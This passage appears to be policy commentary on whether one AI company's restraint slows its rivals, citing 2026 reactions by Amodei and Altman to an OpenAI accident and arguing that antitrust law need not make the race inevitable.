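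A company's restraint does much less about the danger that somebody else will build an uncontrollable system first, unless it changes what rivals do. Gan's model predicts that it would, to a limited extent. There were some signs in 2026 that the companies influenced each other. Amodei cited OpenAI's accident as a reason for everyone to slow down, and Altman supported the idea within days. But it was mostly alarm about the accident that spread, and nobody has yet shown that one company trained more slowly because another had done so.

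The companies' strongest remaining excuse is that they cannot lawfully promise one another to stop. That obstacle is real, but it comes from a statute that Congress can amend and an administration's choice not to help, so it does not make the race inevitable. A company can still pause alone, accept inspectors or ask for a law that would bind all its competitors.
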